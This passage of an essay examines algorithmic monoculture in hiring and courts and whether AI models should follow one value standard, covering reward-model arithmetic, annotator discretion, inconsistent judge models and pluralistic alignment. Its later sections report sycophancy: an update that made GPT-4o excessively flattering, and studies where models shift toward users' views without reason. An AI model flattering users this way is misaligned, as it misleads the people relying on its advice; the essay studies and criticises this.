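A shared algorithm might instead give people too much control, because everyone could learn to game the same test, but with many algorithms an applicant could still pick one firm and game its test. Hedden and Raghavan also imagine that half of colleges accept one admissions exam and half accept another. If every college accepted both, most students could prepare for the exam that suited them and still apply anywhere. Students with the time and money to prepare for both would lose an advantage.

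Hedden and Raghavan take the objection about information more seriously. Many independent opinions contain more information than one, and in their simulations firms with separate algorithms hired better people than firms that shared a single, equally accurate algorithm. Firms did better still when they shared an algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates. But Hedden and Raghavan admit that building such an algorithm may be impractical, since someone would have to keep collecting the separate opinions. Separate decision-makers are also more likely to try options that a shared algorithm would rule out after a few bad results. They think this may be the best argument against monoculture, though a shared algorithm can avoid the problem if it is designed to experiment.

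### Courts don't compete for defendants

Hedden and Raghavan leave criminal justice to future research. Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, claims that the 2021 result carries over to law and that monoculture could create "dangerous precedents", but gives no evidence. In the hiring model, the quality of hires falls because two firms want the same people. When Judge Oakes sentences a burglar, he doesn't affect which cases Judge Lind gets. If an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than either judge, using it in both courtrooms should reduce mistakes overall. The hiring model would fit better if the judges had to share a few places on a treatment programme.

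The defence based on a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply here either. If shared software makes every prison sentence a month too long, nobody gets a shorter sentence as a result. Hedden and Raghavan accept a similar point about film awards, where a shared ranking could leave more actors without a prize because every jury can choose the same person.

Creel and Hellman's argument also needs changes to apply to criminal courts. When employers share an algorithm, a job applicant loses the choice of decision-makers, but a defendant never had that choice because she has one judge and can't apply to another court. However, if the same software advises on her bail, sentence and parole, an early mistake could affect every later decision. An isolated arbitrary decision also matters more in court, because a judge owes every defendant a decision based on the law, while an employer may owe applicants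 no good reason for her choice. For the same reason, choosing a model at random would be much harder to defend in sentencing than in hiring.

### What courts learn from disagreement

Appeals give defendants a second opinion, which is worth less if both courts rely on the same software. Suppose trial judges get 10 per cent of cases wrong, every mistake leads to an appeal, and appeal judges correct 80 per cent of the mistakes without adding any of their own. Then 2 per cent of cases are still wrong after appeal. Now suppose both courts follow an algorithm that gets 5 per cent of cases wrong. It makes half as many mistakes as the trial judges but repeats all of them on appeal, so 5 per cent of cases are still wrong. Real judges would catch some of the algorithm's mistakes, and the courts could also avoid the problem by using different systems.

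Disagreement between courts can also show that a legal question needs an answer. The US Supreme Court often takes a case because federal appeal courts have interpreted the same law differently. The justices can then compare the arguments and see how each interpretation has worked. If all the lower courts followed one AI system's interpretation, the question might never reach the Supreme Court.

Marmor's argument that courts can learn by trying different rulings also applies to sentencing. Suppose a new treatment programme keeps 60 per cent of offenders from committing another crime, but nobody knows this yet. If a court tries it on five people and drops it if fewer than three succeed, there is a 32 per cent chance that the court will drop it. If every court follows that one trial, there is the same 32 per cent chance that the programme will disappear everywhere. If five courts run separate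 trials, the chance that all five will drop it is only 0.3 per cent.

Judges learn nothing from arbitrary differences in each other's sentencing. Disagreement is most useful when judges give reasons that others can test, or when someone tracks what happened to the people they sentenced.

### Can a system trained on old rulings keep up?

A judge who is outvoted may still influence later cases. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains, and only Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. In 1954 the court unanimously ruled against segregation in public schools. A system trained on rulings from the decades in between would probably have treated Harlan's view as an error.

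In 2019, the legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman predicted that AI would push courts towards "codified justice", which favours standardisation over discretion. Rebecca Crootof warned the same year of *technological-legal lock-in*, in which systems built on past decisions slow legal change. Judges who follow a system's advice can reinforce this effect, because their rulings become its later training data.

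Suppose a system recommends whichever result was more common over the past ten years. All the judges now think the usual result is wrong, but they are busy and follow the system in 80 per cent of cases. After ten years, 80 per cent of the rulings in the system's data still have the old result, so the system will keep recommending it indefinitely, although no judge agrees with that result.

One reply is that engineers can update software faster than courts change precedent. When a supreme court overrules a case, a new instruction could reach every courtroom the same day, while some judges might otherwise rely on the old rule for months. A system can also use the new judgment directly, before hundreds of later rulings have followed it. If the law has clearly changed, a well-maintained system may help courts apply the new rule sooner.

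But somebody first has to decide that the law should change. In the example, a fast update would not help, because from the data, most judges would seem content with the old result. The update could also come from a company or a court's managers, who don't have to hear both sides or publish reasons as a supreme court does. A mistaken update would reach every courtroom as quickly as a correct one.

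Courts could reduce the risk by having judges decide a small random share of cases, perhaps one in twenty, without the software. In the example, all of those cases would have the new result. An appeal court that saw them would know within a year that the judges had changed their minds, and could read their reasons.

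## Should AI models be aligned to one value standard?

Judges, officials and private citizens increasingly consult general-purpose language models such as Claude and GPT. Each model applies the same value standard, which its developer chose, in every courtroom, office and home. Developers could keep to a single standard or build models that support several, and their choice affects how much legitimate variation remains.

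### From a document to a reward

The standard usually begins as a document, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models or OpenAI's Model Spec. The document alone is not enough to train a model, because training requires many examples. A person or a model has to compare pairs of answers and mark the one that fits the document better. Human annotators once did nearly all of this work, but models now do a lot of it. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude writes conversations in which the constitution might matter and ranks possible responses.

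In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the best-known alignment method, engineers use people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The finished model may still depart from the developer's written specification. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the company's Model Spec prohibited.

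### How 60 per cent becomes 98 per cent

Suppose Leila lives in Berlin and her father lives in Izmir. She asks a chatbot whether to turn down a promotion and move home to look after him. Answer A is to take the promotion and pay for his care, and answer B is to move home. The developer shows both answers to many annotators, and 60 per cent prefer A.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the gap between two answers' rewards into the probability that an annotator prefers one of them:

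P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

If 60 per cent prefer A, the gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405.

The engineers then train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its earlier behaviour, so that it keeps its general ability with language. A number called β sets the penalty for moving. The best the model can do under this penalty is to give each answer a probability proportional to

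π_ref × exp(reward / β)

where π_ref is the answer's probability before this training. If the model started out equally likely to give either answer, the odds of A over B are now 1.5 raised to the power 1/β:

| β | Odds of A over B | How often Leila gets A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 to 1 | 98% |

When β is 0.1, Leila gets answer B about once in 59 conversations, although two annotators in five preferred it. An answer preferred by 55 per cent of annotators would be given 88 per cent of the time. These figures assume that training reaches its optimum, but real training often stops earlier, so actual figures will vary. The majority's answer can nearly always win without anyone deciding that it should, because of a setting that engineers chose for other reasons.

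The reward also doesn't distinguish between two explanations for the 60 per cent. Every annotator may have been unsure and leaned slightly towards A, or 60 in every hundred may have been certain of A while the other 40, from places where people expect adult children to care for their parents, were certain of B. The reward gap is 0.405 in both cases. A majority-vote label on a social media post loses the same information, but here losing it affects advice on almost any subject.

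### How similar are the models' answers?

If several developers train their models in similar ways, switching to another company's chatbot may not help Leila much. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the responses of 21 language models. The people's preferences varied significantly more than the models' responses. Hiring more annotators doesn't solve this, because they can choose only between the answers they are shown. If both answers tell Leila to take the promotion and differ only in tone, an annotator who thinks she should go home can't express that preference.

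Models from different companies also seem to rank principles in a similar order. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. When principles conflicted, all three tended to favour supporting democracy and respecting human rights and non-Western views, although DeepSeek gave more priority to being helpful. Newer models may be more or less similar to each other.

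In 2024, Tao and colleagues compared several GPT models' answers to a values survey with people's answers in more than a hundred countries. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's in most but not all cases. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a different study, which found that ChatGPT's mixture of cultural values matched no real population. These findings are compatible, since a model can be closer to Swedes than to Egyptians without answering as Swedes do.

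Survey answers are only a rough guide to the advice a model gives. A model that selects "disagree" on a statement about duty to parents might still discuss that duty sensitively with Leila. Agreement between models isn't always bad, since few people would want one of them to rank human rights last for the sake of variety. Similarity is more of a problem on questions like Leila's, where thoughtful people give different answers.

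### What the annotators decide

Even a developer who wants a single standard needs people or models to apply it. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that principles such as avoiding harm and respecting free speech don't specify how to trade one off against the other in borderline cases, so whoever labels the answers has to decide. Buyl and colleagues call this latitude *alignment discretion* and compare it to the discretion of judges.

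Buyl and colleagues studied two public datasets in which human annotators had compared pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4o checked each pair against 21 principles, one at a time, and decided which answer each principle favoured, if any. In 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, the principles conflicted, so the annotator had to choose between principles. In the rest, either no principle favoured either answer, or at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it. Buyl and colleagues call the second case a consensus.

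Human annotators went against the consensus in 29 per cent of such pairs in one dataset and 14 per cent in the other. Buyl and colleagues describe these choices as arbitrary, and some probably were careless. But the figures may overstate the problem. Anthropic, which collected the first dataset, had largely let its annotators use their own intuitions about harm, so they weren't trying to apply these 21 principles. A consensus can also consist of one principle. If "be obedient" is the only principle that applies to a pair and the annotator chooses the less obedient answer because it is kinder, her choice counts as arbitrary even though she had a reason. The dataset doesn't record that reason, just as the Harwick clerk's table doesn't record the driving convictions. The consensus also depends on how GPT-4o interprets each principle, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge.

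They also tested whether models learn the annotators' priorities. For each annotator or model, they ranked the principles by how often each one won when it conflicted with another. They then compared rankings by the percentage of principle pairs placed in opposite orders, which would be 50 per cent by chance. A reward model built on Llama-3, an open model from Meta, reversed 14 per cent of the pairs in the first dataset's human ranking. But a Llama-3 language model trained with such a reward model reversed 71 per cent, compared with 69 per cent before that training.

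The reward model learned the annotators' priorities, but the language model apparently did not. The language model may simply have been bad at the test, since it went against the consensus 67 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better but still reversed more than a third of the pairs. A developer who carefully chose annotators to represent a country would therefore need to check the finished model as well as the labels.

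### One rule alone and 57 together

Models can also apply the same rule differently. In *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, five models applied 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution to 5,000 real conversations. On 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. Small individual differences can produce that much disagreement. If each of five judges independently departed from the usual answer 13 per cent of the time, they would all agree in only about half of the cases. Still, models that apply the same written standard differently aren't really aligned to one standard.

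Even a single model may give conflicting verdicts on the same conversation. Liao and colleagues had six judge models check 500 conversations against 57 rules adapted from the Model Spec, applying the rules both individually and as a set. Breaking any rule counts as breaking the whole set, so the two methods should give the same verdict. They conflicted in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations with two rules, and in 40 to 80 per cent with all 57. In nearly all the significant changes, the models were more lenient when they applied the rules as a set.

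Some of this growth would happen even if the models read the full set perfectly. Suppose a judge wrongly finds a violation in one conversation in a hundred each time it checks a single rule. Over 57 separate checks, it will wrongly flag about 44 per cent of harmless conversations at least once. We can't tell from the conflict rate which verdict was right. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as being concise or creative, where a judge that checks only that one rule could easily be too strict.

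Lawyers would also expect surrounding rules to make some difference, since they read a statute as a whole. In one of the conversations on Liao and colleagues' project page, a chatbot urged a slightly drunk user to take the wheel from a much drunker driver. A judge model found a violation of the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour when it was given only that rule, but no violation when it was given all 57. The rule about preventing imminent harm might justify the second verdict, although calling a taxi would have satisfied both rules. In another conversation, a user in distress asked whether their family would be better off if they died, and the chatbot said yes. The judge found that this violated the rule against encouraging self-harm when it was given that rule alone, but found no violation when it was given the full set, even though nothing in the other 56 rules could excuse the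 answer.

Value pluralism does not justify such a reversal. A pluralist may accept that two communities have different rules about what a chatbot can say, but here the rule, the conversation and the judge were all the same.

Liao and colleagues tried several remedies. Making the models give a verdict on every rule before the overall one made three of them more consistent but two others less so. Training one judge worked better. They rewarded it when its verdict on the whole set matched its earlier verdicts on single rules, and its conflict rate fell from 71 to 38 per cent. They note that they could equally have trained it in the other direction. If its verdicts on single rules were too strict, the training will have made its overall verdicts too strict more often.

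In another experiment, software rewrote the rules while the judge stayed the same. The two best versions, which both added explicit priorities and exemptions, resolved the conflict in about a fifth of conversations and created a new one in 4 per cent. Rewriting the rules this way seems the better remedy where they really compete, because anyone can read the priorities and object to them.

### Three ways to serve several standards

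Suppose a developer fixes these faults and has a model that applies any standard reliably. It could still be wrong to give Leila, and everyone else, answers from only one. Sorensen and colleagues set out three alternatives in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024):

- An *Overton* pluralist model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.
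- A *steerable* model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when someone directs it to.
- A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a target population would.

An Overton model would explain to Leila why some people would take the promotion and others would go home. It might add that her father could move to Berlin. A steerable model would answer according to her religion if she asked it to. A distributional model would recommend the promotion in 60 per cent of conversations and going home in the other 40 per cent.

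The distributional model is a poor choice for personal advice. If Leila is equally likely to share any annotator's view, a model that always gives answer A will suit her 60 per cent of the time. A model that picks at random in proportion to the annotators' views will suit her only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Asking her what she and her father want would work better than either. Distributional models are more useful for predicting how a population would answer a survey. Sorensen and colleagues found evidence that standard alignment training makes models worse at this, as one would expect from the arithmetic of β.

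Courts need different kinds of pluralism for different kinds of variation. Where provinces set their own theft thresholds, a model should be steerable, so that it applies Jilin's rule in Jilin. Where the law leaves the weighing to the judge, as in Nadia's pharmacy burglary, an Overton model could present both prison and treatment with the reasons for each. This would help prevent the flattening that Schwartz fears. A distributional model would recommend prison to some judges and treatment to others at random, so no offender could learn why she received her sentence, even if the overall mix of sentences looked right.

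Researchers have made some progress in building such models. An earlier Overton system, Modular Pluralism, combined a main model with several models of particular communities and needed another model to summarise their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives by itself. Somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. If the training data leave out a minority's view, the model can omit it too and still look balanced.

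According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), steering mostly means adapting a model to a culture or to one user. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) instead tests whether models can follow the policies of different organisations. In one field, the models' decisions were about equally accurate, even though their reasoning differed greatly in how well it followed the policy. Suppose a housing charity gives priority to families with young children. A model that favours large households will often pick the same families, and anyone who checks only its decisions might not notice the difference until a couple with one baby applies.

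Current models seem to handle conflicts of values badly unless someone steers them. Bao and colleagues wrote 91 prompts in which goals conflicted, legitimate groups disagreed or important information was missing. They gave the prompts to four models and judged that only 13.7 per cent of the 364 responses dealt with the difficulty properly, and another 13.5 per cent did so in part. Many of the rest looked acceptable, for example because they gave the mainstream view without mentioning any other. Bao and colleagues present this as a demonstration rather than a benchmark. They chose the prompts to be hard, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users meet the problem.

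### Local communities or a public vote

Steering an AI system requires someone with the right to do so, and Leibo and colleagues (2025) would give much of that right to communities. They reject the assumption that rational people would agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough, and treat lasting disagreement as normal. They think that an AI system should learn what is appropriate in a particular setting, that communities should be able to adapt it, and that many overlapping bodies should govern it instead of one.

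This argument is about how people who disagree can live together, so it doesn't depend on value pluralism being true. It works best when everyone knows which community's norms apply, as in a hospital, where patients and staff are in the same building and under the same law. But Leila belongs to two communities that may expect different things of her, and choosing between them is a large part of her problem.

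A developer could instead ask the public to write one standard. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The organisers trained a model on the principles that different groups of participants supported. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did about as well on other tests.

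The organisers left out proposals that divided the participants, such as one that an AI should put the common good above individual rights. This was reasonable, because a narrow majority would have been a weak basis for imposing either view. But as a result, the process produced principles that most people already shared and did not settle the contested ones. A thousand Americans also can't speak for users in Kenya or India. A larger, more international vote would be fairer, though it would probably leave even fewer principles that everyone supported.

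### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Both companies now combine a few fixed limits with considerable room for judgment. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution*, from January 2026, the final authority on its vision for Claude, but admits that Claude may not always live up to it. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* lists seven things that Claude must never do, including helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, attacking critical infrastructure and helping a group to seize illegitimate and extreme power. Beyond these limits, Anthropic mostly avoids taking sides on specific values in the constitution. It wants people "across the political spectrum" to see Claude as fair and trustworthy.

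OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, and honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) names the other two as human agency and care. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, businesses that build on its models direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within those limits. OpenAI also added a default that models should follow relevant social norms.

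That default allows for local variation, but it leaves open whose norms are relevant when Leila writes from Berlin about her father in Izmir. The previous October's version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) limited adaptation in OpenAI's own products. Unless local law required otherwise, adapting ChatGPT to a place or a person could change only the model's lowest-ranking principles, which OpenAI calls guidelines. Local laws could therefore produce more variation than local customs could.

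Such documents rely heavily on examples, as law does on precedents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples several considerations all support the same answer, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. If he is right, annotators and judge models will still decide most of the hard cases in ways the published standard doesn't show.

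### Could pluralism protect injustice?

If a model adopts whatever standard its user or employer prefers, it will adopt bad ones too. For example, if a housing office has long put single mothers at the bottom of its waiting list, a steerable model that learned this practice would continue it and write polite reasons for each refusal. A model with one fair standard would instead flag the practice as unfair.

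This objection is serious for steering by habit but weaker for steering by authority. A law that lets provinces set theft thresholds authorises Jilin's rule, but no law authorised the housing office to punish single mothers, so the developer has no reason to respect that practice as a local standard. Benvenisti's point about the margin of appreciation still applies, though, because a legislature can also pass an unjust law against a minority.

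A single standard can also be unjust, because the people who write it have blind spots and their mistakes affect every user. If ten agencies have different standards and one agency is prejudiced, claimants and journalists can at least compare it with the other nine.

### Could steering turn into flattery?

A model that adapts to each user may tell people what they want to hear. Suppose 60 of its users think adult children should put their careers first, 40 think they should put their parents first, and the model agrees with each of them. Its combined answers match the population exactly, so it would get a perfect score on a test of distributional pluralism, even though it never showed any user a view different from their own.

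Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, think pluralism usually fails this way in today's chatbots. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and reward models learn this from their choices. The three researchers therefore want a model, within a conversation, to admit that its view is one of several, point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position only when given a reason, not just because the user insists. If Leila mentions that her father has refused to have a paid carer, the model should reconsider its advice. If she only repeats that she wants the promotion, it shouldn't start telling her that her father will be fine.

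Vishwarupe and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on roughly 300 prompts about contested values. Both models tended to move towards the user's view and seldom gave good reasons for doing so. The test was small and relied on a scoring guide for what counts as a principled change of mind. The researchers acknowledge that people with different values might write that guide differently.

Flattery is a particular danger when the person steering the model also benefits from its answer. Judge Oakes could tell a model that he values deterrence and get a fluent argument for sending Nadia to prison. If the model follows the legislature's instructions instead, it must also show him the treatment order, whatever he prefers.

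### Do some decisions need one rule?

An adviser can present several answers, but an agent that acts for someone often has to choose one. If Leila's employer offers her a promotion and wants a reply by midnight, her AI assistant can accept, decline or ask for more time, but it can do only one of these. Public agencies have the same problem on a larger scale. Rosa's claim for disability benefits, for example, shouldn't depend on whether the official's model applies a generous or a strict reading of the law.

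An institution that owes everyone the same treatment has good reasons to apply one rule, but those reasons don't support one rule for all institutions. A developer who gave Scottish and English officials the same model, with one view of care at home, would remove a difference that voters had chosen.

The need for a single action also doesn't mean that the model should choose that action. Leila's assistant can ask her before it replies. An agency can settle how to read a disputed definition, publish its reading and instruct the model to follow it.

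### A floor under the differences

The most promising arrangement is probably a short list of limits that apply everywhere, with standards that can differ beyond those limits. Most developers already have something like this. Every answer should have to meet the limits, however well it scores on other values. Bao and colleagues point out that when a reward adds up scores for different values, a high score on one can cancel a serious failure on another. Suppose answer X scores 10 for helpfulness and −4 for safety, and answer Y scores 4 and 1. With equal weights, X averages 3 and Y averages 2.5, so training favours the unsafe answer. A minimum safety score of zero would rule out X before the remaining answers were compared.

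The results from Liao and colleagues suggest keeping the floor short and checking each of its rules separately. In their tests, judges that saw all 57 rules together became more lenient, even about rules from the Model Spec's highest tier, such as the one on preventing imminent harm. Separate checks avoid this, but they produce more false alarms as the list grows. With a 1 per cent false alarm rate for each rule, seven rules would wrongly flag about 7 per cent of harmless answers, and 57 rules would flag about 44 per cent.

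A floor with only a few rules will disappoint people on both sides. Someone who wants to protect minorities will ask why it doesn't include a rule against discrimination. If the developer adds one, a religious school may ask whether it can still prefer teachers of its own faith. Courts have argued about such exceptions for decades, and a one-line rule won't settle them. Such a floor prevents catastrophes and obvious abuses, but laws and appeals would still have to catch most of the injustice that worries critics of pluralism.

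### No jurisdiction, no electorate and no appeal

The institutions around courts make it possible to let judges differ. A court has a territory, so people know which law applies to them. Voters choose the legislature that writes the law. Somebody who loses can usually appeal to a higher court, which reads the first judge's reasons.

A general-purpose model has none of these. The same model answers Leila in Berlin and her father in Izmir. OpenAI's chain of command, which ranks the instructions of the company, its business customers and its users, partly serves the function of a jurisdiction. But it includes only those who build or use the product, so it leaves out Leila's father, although her decision affects him most.

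Users don't elect the people who write the standard. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that "more people can access, understand, and help shape", but users who send comments can't vote out the Model Spec's writers. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* notes that Anthropic doesn't say who must approve changes to its constitution. The same article accepts that it's too early to make the document hard to amend, which seems right while Anthropic is still learning from its mistakes. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany objects that Anthropic wrote the text mainly for Claude and underplays its effects on people. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote the Model Spec mainly for human readers.

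Appeals are the hardest part to replace. If a judge misreads the law, the mistake affects one defendant, and a higher court may correct it before other judges copy it. Buyl and colleagues point out that a model can repeat a mistaken reading across millions of conversations at once. Leila can ask again or try another chatbot, but neither will correct the answer that the next person gets. The same company writes the standard, interprets it, trains the model and decides whether the model complied. An outside body could review disputed answers and publish its reasons, as the Oversight Board does for Meta's moderation decisions. It would review only a few cases, but developers could use its rulings to correct the instructions the model follows in all the others.

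A court or agency that adopts a model can supply most of what is missing. It has a jurisdiction and laws passed by elected legislators, and people can appeal its decisions. It can give the model the institution's rules, specify which choices the law leaves open, and record both. The developer's views on deterrence or family duty should then not affect the result.

Leila has no such institution, but she doesn't need one, because she and her father decide whether she goes home, not an official. A model can help by telling her what they would probably lose with each choice and asking whether she has talked to him yet.
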